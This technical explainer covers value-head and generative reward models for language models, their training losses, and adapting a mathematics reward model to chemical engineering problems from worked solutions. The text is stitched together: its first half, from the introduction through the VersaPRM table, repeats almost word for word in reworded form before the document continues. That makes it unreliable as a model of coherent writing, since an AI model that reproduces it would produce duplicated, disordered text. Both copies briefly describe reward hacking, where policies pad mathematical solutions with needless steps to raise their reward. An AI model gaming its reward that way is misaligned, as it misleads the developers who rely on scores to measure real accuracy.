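# Generative and Value-Head Reward Models, and Adapting Them to New Domains from Ground-Truth Solutions

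## What a reward model does and the two forms it takes

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a proposed answer to a problem. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers or to train a language model. Most of these reward models are themselves language models, altered in one of two ways. A value-head reward model outputs the score directly as a number, while a generative reward model writes a judgement in words, from which the developer derives a score. Much of the work on both forms has focused on mathematics, and a reward model that does well there can do poorly in other fields. Teams in those fields often have no rated answers to train on, only problems with solutions they know to be correct.

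### From a language model to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its input, the network computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which depends on that token and the tokens before it. The output layer turns the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To produce text, software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the input and repeats. The last hidden state therefore contains everything the network has computed that bears on the next token, and a developer who wants a score instead of a word can compute it from that same hidden state.

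*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model as a function $R_\theta(x)$ that returns a real number, where $\theta$ is the model's trainable parameters. The input $x$ contains the problem, the answer with its reasoning and, optionally, context such as a reference answer. The language model that wrote the answer is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action, which here is the next token.

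The simpler use of the score is best-of-N. The policy generates N answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to one problem $p$, the reward model scores each, and the user keeps the answer

$$y_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_{i} R_\theta(p, y_i).$$

Using a reward model to choose among N answers does not change the policy. Only the order of the scores matters, and if all N answers are wrong, no reward model can help. Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer among the N, needs no reward model, so a reward model is worth running only if it does better than majority voting.

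Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the policy. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. For a score on the complete answer, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R_\theta(p, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

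the average reward of the policy $\pi$ minus a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the mean is 0.35, and training makes the 0.9 answer more likely and the other three less.

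Errors in the reward model do more harm when training a policy than in best-of-N. In best-of-N, an error can lead the user to pick one bad answer, but training makes the policy produce more of whatever kind of bad answer scores well, which is called reward hacking. Liu and colleagues describe policies that learned to pad mathematical solutions with correct but unnecessary steps, which raised the reward without changing accuracy.

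### One wrong answer, scored both ways

A sealed rigid vessel holds gas at 27 °C and an absolute pressure of 1.00 bar. Suppose the policy is asked for the pressure after the gas is heated to 54 °C. It answers that pressure is proportional to temperature at constant volume, that the temperature has doubled, and that the pressure is therefore 2.00 bar. The proportionality and the multiplication are correct, but the law holds for absolute temperature. The gas goes from about 300 K to about 327 K, so the pressure rises to 1.09 bar.

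To build a value-head reward model, a developer replaces a language model's output layer with a much smaller one. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the usual design as a single linear layer that maps the last token's hidden state to one number. The model processes the problem and answer together in one pass and outputs a score, such as −1.7.

What −1.7 means depends on the training data. Many value-head models are trained on comparisons between two answers using the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. Here $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Adding ten to every score leaves this probability unchanged, so −1.7 is meaningful only relative to other scores. If a correct answer to the same problem scores 0.8, the difference is 2.5, which gives an estimated 92% chance that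 the correct answer is better. Other value-head models are trained on answers labeled right or wrong, and for those, $\sigma(-1.7) = 0.15$ means an estimated 15% chance that the answer is correct. Neither kind of score shows that the error involves the Celsius scale.

A generative reward model keeps its output layer. The developer supplies the problem, the answer and an instruction to judge, and the model might generate: "The gas law requires absolute temperature. 27 °C is 300 K and 54 °C is 327 K, so the pressure rises by a factor of 1.09, not 2. Is the answer correct? No." The last word is the verdict and the text before it is the rationale. Some generative reward models skip the rationale and go straight to the verdict. To get a score that can rank answers, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, take the probabilities the model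 assigns to the two possible verdicts and normalise them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.04 to Yes and 0.92 to No, the score is about 0.04. An engineer can also read the rationale and check the conversion to kelvin, which is an advantage, though a model can write a fluent rationale for a wrong verdict. Generating the rationale takes more computation because the model produces it one token at a time. Other judges compare two answers at once. In the prompt that Lambert reprints, the judge explains its comparison and ends with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie.

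Learned rewards for language models began with human preferences. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists early work on control problems, summarisation and instruction-following, and describes a recipe that ChatGPT made famous: train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to people's preferences between answers, then optimise the first model against the reward model. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) instead trained verifiers only on whether a solution reached the right final answer. The verifiers scored many sampled solutions to each problem, and the highest-ranked one became the output. Judgements written as text came later. Developers first prompted general-purpose language models to compare chatbot answers, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge, and then trained models specifically for judging.

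### A value head is not a value function

The term "value head" causes confusion because reinforcement learning already had a value function, also called a critic, which does a different job. A critic predicts how much reward is still to come from an unfinished answer. It is also often a language model with a small layer on top that outputs a number, so its code can look nearly the same as a value-head reward model's.

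In the vessel example, suppose the policy has so far written only "at constant volume, pressure is proportional to temperature", which contains no error. If this policy goes on to convert to kelvin in six attempts out of ten, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a good critic outputs 0.6 at that point. If the policy then writes "the temperature has doubled", the critic's output should fall close to zero. The reward model scores the answer once it is complete, and its score should not depend on who wrote it. The critic's forecast is specific to one policy, so the training algorithm has to keep updating the critic as the policy improves and the right forecast for the same opening words rises.

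Training uses the critic's forecast as a baseline and reinforces tokens that lead to more reward than the critic predicted. Liu and colleagues note that PPO, an older algorithm that works this way, runs four models at once: the policy, the reference copy, the reward model and the critic. GRPO drops the critic and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. A team can therefore run GRPO with a value-head reward model and no value function.

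The boundary between reward models and value functions blurs in places. The 2021 mathematics verifiers make a prediction after every token, as a critic does. Lambert distinguishes the two by their training, since such a verifier learns offline from fixed labels of correct and incorrect solutions, while a value function learns from the current policy's attempts as training goes on. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, can also blur the boundary. Liu and colleagues point out that a step's label may record either whether the step is correct or how likely it is to lead to a correct final answer, and a model that learns the latter is effectively a value model.

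### What 2,000 worked solutions contain

Suppose a team has a mathematics reward model and 2,000 chemical engineering problems, each with a worked solution that ends in a result. The problems range from gas laws and mass balances to heat exchangers and reactor sizing. The team wants to rank a policy's answers to such problems, including problems for which the team has no worked solution, and to train the policy to answer better.

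The team may not need a reward model. When a problem ends in a single number, a checker (a fixed procedure that decides whether an answer is correct) can compare the policy's number with the known one, and developers routinely train on such checks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the source of the reward separately, and found that neither mattered much for mathematics and code. Training on chat prompts with a reward model came close to training on mathematics with a checker. On open-ended tasks, the gains required a reward model, and with a checker they levelled off whatever the prompts. A checker may therefore be enough if the team only wants better numerical answers on problems like the 2,000. It can't check answers to a new problem without a reference solution, and it does not help much with a question such as "explain why the column floods".

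Each of the 2,000 items in the team's collection is a solution pair, which is a problem and its ground-truth solution. A preference pair is a problem with two answers, one of them marked as better. The solution pairs contain no wrong answers, so a reward model that learned to call every answer correct would fit them perfectly. The Bradley-Terry objective cannot be computed on them, because it needs a rejected answer to compare with the preferred one.

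The team can generate the missing half. *V-STaR* (2024) describes the method used for the 2021 verifiers, which was to sample several candidate solutions to each training problem and label each one correct or incorrect. Sixteen attempts at each of the 2,000 problems would give 32,000 labelled answers. A problem with six correct attempts and ten incorrect ones yields sixty preference pairs, because each correct attempt can be paired with each incorrect one. The ground-truth solution is used to label the attempts and need not appear in any of the pairs.

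### Why a mathematics reward model may fail here

A reward model trained on mathematics can miss the error in the answer of 2.00 bar, because the mathematics is correct and the mistake is about how gases behave. Engineering answers also carry units, so 1.09 bar, 109 kPa and 15.8 psi are the same answer. When a result depends on property data from a table, two careful engineers may differ by a per cent or two and both be right. Engineering also has errors that scarcely exist in mathematics, such as using gauge pressure instead of absolute pressure, mass fractions instead of mole fractions, or a correlation outside its range. Training on mathematics does little to make a model score these errors low.

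Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, measured the loss. They took open process reward models for mathematics and applied them to MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. For each question a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 16 answers. The researchers compared plain majority voting with a vote in which each answer counted in proportion to its reward score. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly, with two of the reward models:

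| Subject | Majority vote | Weighted by Math-Shepherd | Weighted by Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | 64.13 | 67.20 |
| Physics | 58.53 | 61.87 | 61.47 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | 60.13 | 60.67 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 75.38 | 75.69 |
| Law | 35.93 | 37.24 | 36.28 |
| History | 49.20 | 49.87 | 49.40 |

Each subject has only about 150 questions, so the two-point gain in chemistry amounts to about three questions, and I would not draw conclusions from the order of neighbouring rows.

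## What a reward model does and the two forms it takes

A reward model takes a problem and a proposed answer and returns a score for the answer. Developers of language models use these scores to pick the best of several answers or to train a language model. Most of these reward models are themselves language models, altered in one of two ways. A value-head reward model outputs a number directly. A generative reward model writes a judgement in words, from which the developer derives a score. Much of the work on both forms has focused on mathematics, and a reward model that does well there can do poorly in other fields. Teams in those fields often have no rated answers to train on, only problems with solutions they know to be correct.

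### From a language model to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each input token, the network computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, that depends on that token and everything before it. The output layer turns the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To produce text, software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the input and repeats. The last hidden state therefore contains everything the network has computed that affects the next token, and a developer can use the same hidden state to produce a score instead of a word.

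*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model as a function $R_\theta(x)$ that returns a real number. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$. The input $x$ contains the problem, the answer with its reasoning and, optionally, context such as a reference answer. The language model that wrote the answer is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action, which here is the next token.

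The simpler use of the score is best-of-N. The policy generates N answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to one problem $p$, the reward model scores each, and the user keeps the answer

$$y_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_{i} R_\theta(p, y_i).$$

The policy does not change. Only the order of the scores matters, and if all N answers are wrong, no reward model can help. Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer among the N, takes less compute, so a reward model is worth running only if it outperforms majority voting.

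Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the policy. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. For a score on the complete answer, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[R_\theta(p, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

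the average reward of the policy $\pi$ minus a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the mean is 0.35, and training pushes towards the 0.9 answer and away from the other three.

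Errors in the reward model do more harm when training a policy than in best-of-N, where an error leads the user to pick one bad answer. A policy in training learns to produce more of whatever kind of bad answer scores well, which is called reward hacking. Liu and colleagues describe policies that learned to pad mathematical solutions with correct but unnecessary steps, which raised the reward without improving accuracy.

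### One wrong answer, scored both ways

A sealed rigid vessel holds gas at 27 °C and an absolute pressure of 1.00 bar. What is the pressure after the gas is heated to 54 °C? Suppose the policy's answer is 2.00 bar, because pressure is proportional to temperature at constant volume and the temperature has doubled. The proportionality and the multiplication are right, but the law holds for absolute temperature. The gas goes from about 300 K to about 327 K, so the pressure rises to 1.09 bar.

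To build a value-head reward model, a developer replaces a language model's output layer with a much smaller one. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the usual design, a single linear layer that maps the last token's hidden state to one number. The network processes the problem and the answer together in one pass and outputs a score, such as −1.7.

What −1.7 means depends on the training data. Many value-head models learn from comparisons between two answers, using the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so −1.7 means nothing on its own. If a correct answer to the same problem scores 0.8, the difference is 2.5, which gives an estimated 92% chance that the correct answer is better.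 Other value-head models learn from answers labeled right or wrong. For those, −1.7 gives an estimated $\sigma(-1.7) = 0.15$, or 15%, chance that the answer is correct. Either way, the score doesn't point to the Celsius scale.

A generative reward model keeps its output layer. The developer supplies the problem, the answer and an instruction to judge, and the model might generate: "The gas law requires absolute temperature. 27 °C is 300 K and 54 °C is 327 K, so the pressure rises by a factor of 1.09, not 2. Is the answer correct? No." The last word is the verdict and the reasoning before it is the rationale. Some generative reward models skip the rationale and go straight to the verdict. To get a score that can rank answers, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, take the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible verdicts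 and normalise them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.04 to Yes and 0.92 to No, the score is about 0.04. An engineer can also read the rationale and check the conversion to kelvin, though a model can produce a fluent rationale for a wrong verdict. Generating the rationale takes extra computation because the model produces it one token at a time. Other judges take two answers at once. In the prompt that Lambert reprints, the judge explains its comparison and ends with A or B, or with C for a tie.

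Learned rewards for language models began with human preferences. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists early work on control problems, summarisation and instruction-following, and describes the recipe that ChatGPT made famous: training a model to follow instructions, fitting a reward model to people's preferences between answers, then optimising the first model against the second. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) replaced preference with correctness, judged solely by whether a solution reached the right final answer. Its verifiers scored many sampled solutions to each problem, and the highest-ranked one became the output. Models that write their judgements as text came later. Developers prompted general-purpose language models to compare chatbot answers, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge, and also trained models specifically to judge.

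### A value head is not a value function

The term "value head" causes confusion because reinforcement learning already had a value function, or critic, with a different job, which is to predict how much reward is still to come from an unfinished answer. A critic is also often a language model with a small numerical layer on top, so its code can look nearly the same as that of a value-head reward model.

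In the vessel example, suppose the policy has so far written only "at constant volume, pressure is proportional to temperature", which contains no error. If this policy goes on to convert to kelvin and finish correctly in six attempts out of ten, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a good critic outputs 0.6 at that point. After the words "the temperature has doubled", its output should fall close to zero. The reward model scores the answer once it is complete, and its score should not depend on which policy wrote the answer. The critic's forecast is specific to one policy, so as that policy improves, the right forecast for the same opening words goes up, and the training algorithm has to keep updating the critic to match.

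Training uses the critic's forecast as a baseline and reinforces tokens that lead to more reward than the critic predicted. Liu and colleagues note that PPO, an older algorithm that works this way, runs four models at once: the policy, the reference copy, the reward model and the critic. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline instead, so it doesn't need a critic. GRPO can therefore use a value-head reward model without having a value function.

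The boundary between reward models and value functions is not always clear. The 2021 mathematics verifiers output a prediction after every token, as a critic does, rather than only at the end. Lambert distinguishes the two by how they are trained. Such a verifier learns offline from fixed labels of correct and incorrect solutions, while a value function learns from the current policy's own attempts as training proceeds. Process reward models score each step of a solution. Liu and colleagues point out that a step's label may record either whether the step is correct or how much it should contribute to reaching the final answer, and a model that learns the latter is effectively a value model.

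### What 2,000 worked solutions contain

Suppose a team has a reward model for mathematics and 2,000 chemical engineering problems, each with a worked solution that ends in a result. The problems range from gas laws and mass balances to heat exchangers and reactor sizing. The team wants to rank a policy's answers to chemical engineering problems, including problems the team has no solutions for, and to train the policy to answer better.

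The team may not need a reward model at all. Where a problem ends in a single number, a checker, which is a fixed procedure for deciding whether an answer is correct, can compare the policy's number with the known one. Developers routinely train on such checks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the source of the reward separately, and found that neither mattered much for mathematics and code. Training on chat prompts with a reward model came close to training on mathematics with a checker. On open-ended tasks, the gains required a reward model, and with a checker they levelled off whatever the prompts. If the team only wants better numerical answers on problems like the 2,000, a checker may be enough. However, it cannot score answers to a new problem that has no known solution, and it does not help much with a question such as "explain why the column floods".

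The team's collection consists of 2,000 solution pairs, each containing a problem and its ground-truth solution. A preference pair contains a problem and two answers, one of them marked as better. Because the solution pairs include no wrong answers, a reward model that labeled every answer correct would fit them perfectly. The Bradley-Terry objective can't be computed on them, since it compares a preferred answer with a rejected one.

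The team can generate the missing half by sampling several candidate solutions to each training problem and labelling each one correct or incorrect. *V-STaR* (2024) describes this as the method used for the 2021 verifiers. Sixteen attempts at each of the 2,000 problems would give 32,000 labelled answers. If six attempts at a problem succeed and ten fail, matching each success with each failure yields sixty preference pairs. The team uses the ground-truth solution to label the attempts and need not include it in any of the pairs.

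### Why a mathematics reward model may fail here

The mathematics behind the answer of 2.00 bar is correct, but the physics of gases is wrong. Engineering answers also carry units, so 1.09 bar, 109 kPa and 15.8 psi are the same answer. When a result depends on property data from a table, two careful engineers may differ by a per cent or two and both be right. Engineering solutions can also contain errors that rarely arise in mathematics, such as using gauge pressure instead of absolute pressure, mass fractions instead of mole fractions, or a correlation outside its valid range. Training on mathematics does little to teach a reward model to score these errors low.

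Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, measured the loss. They took open process reward models for mathematics and applied them to MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. For each question a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 16 answers. The researchers compared plain majority voting with a vote in which each answer counted in proportion to its reward score. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, with two of the reward models:

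| Subject | Majority vote | Weighted by Math-Shepherd | Weighted by Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | 64.13 | 67.20 |
| Physics | 58.53 | 61.87 | 61.47 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | 60.13 | 60.67 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 75.38 | 75.69 |
| Law | 35.93 | 37.24 | 36.28 |
| History | 49.20 | 49.87 | 49.40 |

With about 150 questions per subject, the two-point gain in chemistry is only three questions, so the order of neighbouring rows means little. The Qwen model added 4.80 points in mathematics and 0.71 across all other subjects, which is a more reliable difference. Results were worse with best-of-N, where the mathematics models failed to beat majority voting even in the group of subjects closest to mathematics (chemistry, physics, engineering and computer science).

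These results date from February 2025 and concern models that score solutions step by step, so they are a warning to the chemical engineering team rather than a forecast of its results. Multiple-choice questions also avoid problems with units and tolerances, which probably makes the reward models look better than they are.

A reward model can also lose accuracy when the subject stays the same. Liu and colleagues report an experiment in which replacing some words in the answers with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.69%, and translating the prompts into other languages lowered it to 70.29%. Policies also differ in style, some terse and some long-winded, so a team that switches policies can make its reward model less accurate even if the problems are still mathematics. The evidence on harder problems is more mixed. The same survey cites work in which reward models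 trained on easy mathematics still improved results on hard mathematics by 8 to 10% over majority voting, so some of what a reward model learns does carry over. Much of chemical engineering is algebra and arithmetic, so the mathematics model can probably already catch a dropped minus sign in a mass balance. It would have to learn things like the kelvin conversion from the 2,000 solutions.

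## Building a reward model with a value head

A value-head reward model takes about twenty lines of code. It is harder to choose which language model to start from and which loss, the quantity that training reduces, to use. Each loss requires its own kind of data.

### From a base model to a score

The developer starts by choosing a base model, the language model whose network the reward model will reuse. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) compares reward models built on 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, using RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets a prompt right if it gives the better answer the higher score, so guessing earns about 50%. Half of the top entries on the public leaderboard used Llama 3 models as their base. Replacing the Llama model with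 the best alternative of similar size brought relative gains of 3 to 14%, and the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families were ahead most consistently. Because these models date from 2024 or earlier, the size of the effect matters more than which families led.

The base model's earlier training matters too. Ahrabian and colleagues built reward models from several versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The one built from the version trained only to predict text scored 72.9. They also used versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented descendant, from successive stages of its training. The reward model scored 84.2 when built from the version after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), 81.6 from the version after further training on preferences, and 80.2 from the version after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. On the benchmark's reasoning questions, the final version did slightly worse than the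 untuned model (78.5 against 79.1). This is only one family of models, but a team with access to the intermediate versions should probably try them. *AceMath* (2024) also builds its reward model from a supervised fine-tuned model, in its case one for mathematics.

Next, the developer removes the output layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this layer has roughly 128,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, one row for each token in the vocabulary. The value head that replaces it has a single row of 4,096 numbers, plus one more number called the bias.

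The value head reads the hidden state at the last token of the answer, because only that state can reflect the whole problem and answer. This token may not be in the last position of the batch, since software processes texts in batches and fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens. Lambert's sample code finds the right position by counting the real tokens, which works only if the padding comes after the text. If the padding came first, the code would read the wrong position and still return a plausible number.

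The score is then

$$r = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is the row of weights and $b$ is the bias. The value head multiplies each number in $h$ by the matching weight, adds up the results and adds $b$. Training normally adjusts the whole network as well as the new layer. According to Lambert, most developers make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

### The losses and the data they need

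The Bradley-Terry loss uses preference pairs. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default for such data. With $r_c$ for the score of the preferred answer and $r_r$ for the score of the rejected one, it is

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference. Suppose the correct answer to the vessel problem, 1.09 bar, scores 1.2 and the wrong answer, 2.00 bar, scores 0.3. The difference is 0.9, which gives a preference probability of 0.71 and a loss of 0.34. With the two scores swapped, the loss would be 1.24. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the difference, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The bias $b$ is exactly this kind of constant, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss altogether.

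The loss falls as the gap widens but never reaches zero. It is still 0.05 at a gap of 3, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even when they are already in the right order. Disagreement among human annotators limits how far the gap should grow, but a checker picks the same winner every time, so no finite gap minimises the loss. This is another reason to stop training early.

The Bradley-Terry model can't represent ties, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as one of its limitations. Two correct answers to the same problem therefore don't form a usable pair. *AceMath* uses six answers per problem, of which $k$ are correct, and averages the loss over all $k(6-k)$ pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. With three of each, six passes through the network give nine comparisons, whereas scoring each pair separately would take eighteen passes.

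Cross-entropy uses single answers labelled correct or incorrect, with $\sigma(r)$ as the estimated probability of correctness:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\left[z \log \sigma(r) + (1-z)\log(1-\sigma(r))\right],$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. With the same scores as before, the correct answer at 1.2 has a loss of 0.26 and the wrong one at 0.3 has a loss of 0.85. Adding 5 to both now matters a great deal. The loss on the correct answer drops to 0.002, but the loss on the wrong one rises to 5.3. Cross-entropy therefore gives the scale a fixed zero, where a score of 0 means an estimated 50% chance of being correct.

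This loss can use data that Bradley-Terry cannot. If all sixteen attempts at a reactor-sizing problem are wrong, they form no preference pairs, but they still provide sixteen labelled examples. However, a model can reduce its cross-entropy loss by learning which problems are hard. If most attempts at reactor sizing fail, it can give them all low scores, which doesn't help to choose among sixteen answers to one problem. Bradley-Terry removes this shortcut when both answers in each pair address the same problem.

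Some developers apply cross-entropy at every token of the answer rather than once at the end. Lambert points out that every token then gets the label of the final result, which makes the training signal noisy. In the wrong answer about the vessel, even the true statement that pressure is proportional to temperature gets the label "incorrect".

Regression uses answers with graded scores and minimises the squared error $(r - s)^2$ between the predicted score $r$ and the grade $s$. For example, an engineer might give the answer of 2.00 bar two marks out of four because it uses the right law but the wrong temperature scale. A predicted score of 0.3 would then give a loss of $(0.3 - 2)^2 = 2.89$. Grades can record partial success more directly than the other two kinds of data, but someone has to assign them.

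A low squared error also implies a good ranking. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) derives a bound on ordering mistakes that falls as the squared error falls. For example, if every score is within 0.5 of its true grade, two answers whose grades differ by more than 1 can't be ranked in the wrong order. A good ranking doesn't imply a low squared error, because Bradley-Terry scores can order every pair correctly and still be arbitrarily far from the true grades.

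### Comparing scores across problems

If every training pair contains two answers to the same problem, the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores can differ for each problem without changing the loss. Scores for different problems may therefore not be comparable. A correct answer about a heat exchanger might score −6 while the wrong answer of 2.00 bar to a different problem scores 0.3, even if the model ranks the answers to each problem perfectly.

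In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that their best Bradley-Terry model's scores ranged from −33.50 to 2.654 on the RewardBench answers.

This is harmless for best-of-N, where all N answers address one problem, and for GRPO, where subtracting the group mean cancels the constant. But the chemical engineering team can't use these scores to accept every answer above some cutoff, or to find which of its 2,000 problems the policy handles worst. It also can't detect when all sixteen answers to a problem are wrong, because the best of them may still have a high score. Subtracting a running mean from the rewards, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls reward centering, shifts the overall zero point but doesn't remove the differences between problems.

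One way to put scores for different problems on a common scale is to train on pairs that mix problems. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the theory doesn't require both answers in a pair to address the same prompt. In their experiments on chat data, mixed pairs produced better reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were of similar quality. The team could pair a correct answer to a gas-law problem with a wrong answer to a reactor problem. That would again let the model score the problem instead of the answer, so relying on mixed pairs alone would be risky.

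If the team needs a threshold, cross-entropy is the more natural choice. To accept answers with at least an 80% estimated chance of being correct, the team would set the cutoff at $r = 1.39$. These estimates depend on the training data. If 38% of the training answers were correct and an improved policy now gets 80% right, the estimates will probably be too low, so the team should check the cutoff on freshly labelled answers. Regression also allows a threshold, expressed in grades. Wang and colleagues report that their regression scores typically stayed within the training data's 0 to 4 range, and they recommend regression for filtering training data by quality.

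### Which loss works best

Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry with classification, which trains on individual answers with cross-entropy. They used six language models and two chat datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model served as the annotator, so they could control how often the preference labels were wrong. They then used each new reward model to select the best of 500 answers and measured the improvement by the annotator's scores.

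Classification did better overall, and its results fell less as label errors increased, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. A checker that handles units and rounding properly should make few errors, so Bradley-Terry would suit the engineering team better.

However, the experiment differs from the team's situation in two important ways. Sun and colleagues trained small models on fixed text embeddings, not whole language models. They also took their class labels from the preference pairs, so a good answer that lost to a slightly better one counted as a negative example. Labels from a checker don't have this problem, so cross-entropy may do better on the team's data than classification did in this study.

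The evidence on regression comes from data with human ratings. Wang and colleagues had annotators grade individual answers and compare the same answers in pairs, then trained regression and Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On RewardBench, regression on the helpfulness grade scored 93.0 and ordinary Bradley-Terry scored 91.5. The annotators also rated how strongly they preferred the better answer, from 1 to 3. Multiplying each pair's loss by this rating raised Bradley-Terry to 92.7, about level with regression. Training with regression first and then with the weighted Bradley-Terry loss worked best, scoring 93.7, or 94.1 after further adjusting the model's weights.

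On smaller models, Ahrabian and colleagues found a much larger difference. They used the same two sets of annotations with all 40 of their base models, and regression won on 37 of them, by an average of 13 points across all 40. These are the RewardBench scores for six of the models:

| Base model | Regression | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.5 | 76.1 |
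| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 85.9 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Phi-3-small-8k-instruct | 72.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 59.0 | 61.6 |

Ahrabian and colleagues conclude that regression depends less on the quality of the base model and suggest that the gap closes as models get stronger, but their results give mixed support for this. They cite Gemma-2-9b-it as a strong model with a small gap, but its gap of 15.8 points is wider than the average.

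The 10-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model's score of 57.7 looks more like the result of a failed training run than a property of the loss, so the study doesn't show that a properly trained one would be 13 points worse. The Bradley-Terry models made one pass through the data, while the regression models made two. With about 6,800 training pairs in batches of 64, one pass was about 106 updates, and the first 20 used a reduced learning rate as a warm-up. The regression models could also learn from answers that annotators had found equally good, which the preference data leaves out. However, the researchers did report more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry, so a team using it on a small model will probably need more time for tuning.

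Most of the ratings in both regression studies concern helpfulness, so they provide little evidence about correct and incorrect engineering answers. The closest evidence comes from RewardBench's reasoning category, which compares correct with incorrect answers in mathematics and code. In Wang and colleagues' results, ordinary Bradley-Terry scored 97.9 in that category and helpfulness regression scored 95.8. The available labels probably determine the team's choice, because its checker can easily produce pairs and correctness labels, but not grades. Bradley-Terry is a reasonable first choice for ranking, and cross-entropy is better if the team also needs a threshold.

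### Weak points and how to spot them

A value head usually starts with random weights, while the network beneath it has already been trained extensively. The first updates push the hidden states along the direction of $w$, which is still arbitrary, so they can damage useful features before the head has learned anything. The symptom is a high initial loss. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.69 when all scores are equal, so a starting loss well above that means the random head is producing large score differences in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues mention this high initial loss as a reason for starting from their regression model, which raised ordinary Bradley-Terry from 91.5 to 92.7, though some of that gain may have come from the extra information in the ratings. If the team's mathematics reward model has a value head, keeping it avoids the random start.

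Another remedy is to keep the original output layer during training and give it its own loss. *HAF-RM* (2024) reports that with this loss added at a tenth of the normal weight, the model reached the same reward loss in much less time. The model also overfitted sooner, so training had to stop earlier.

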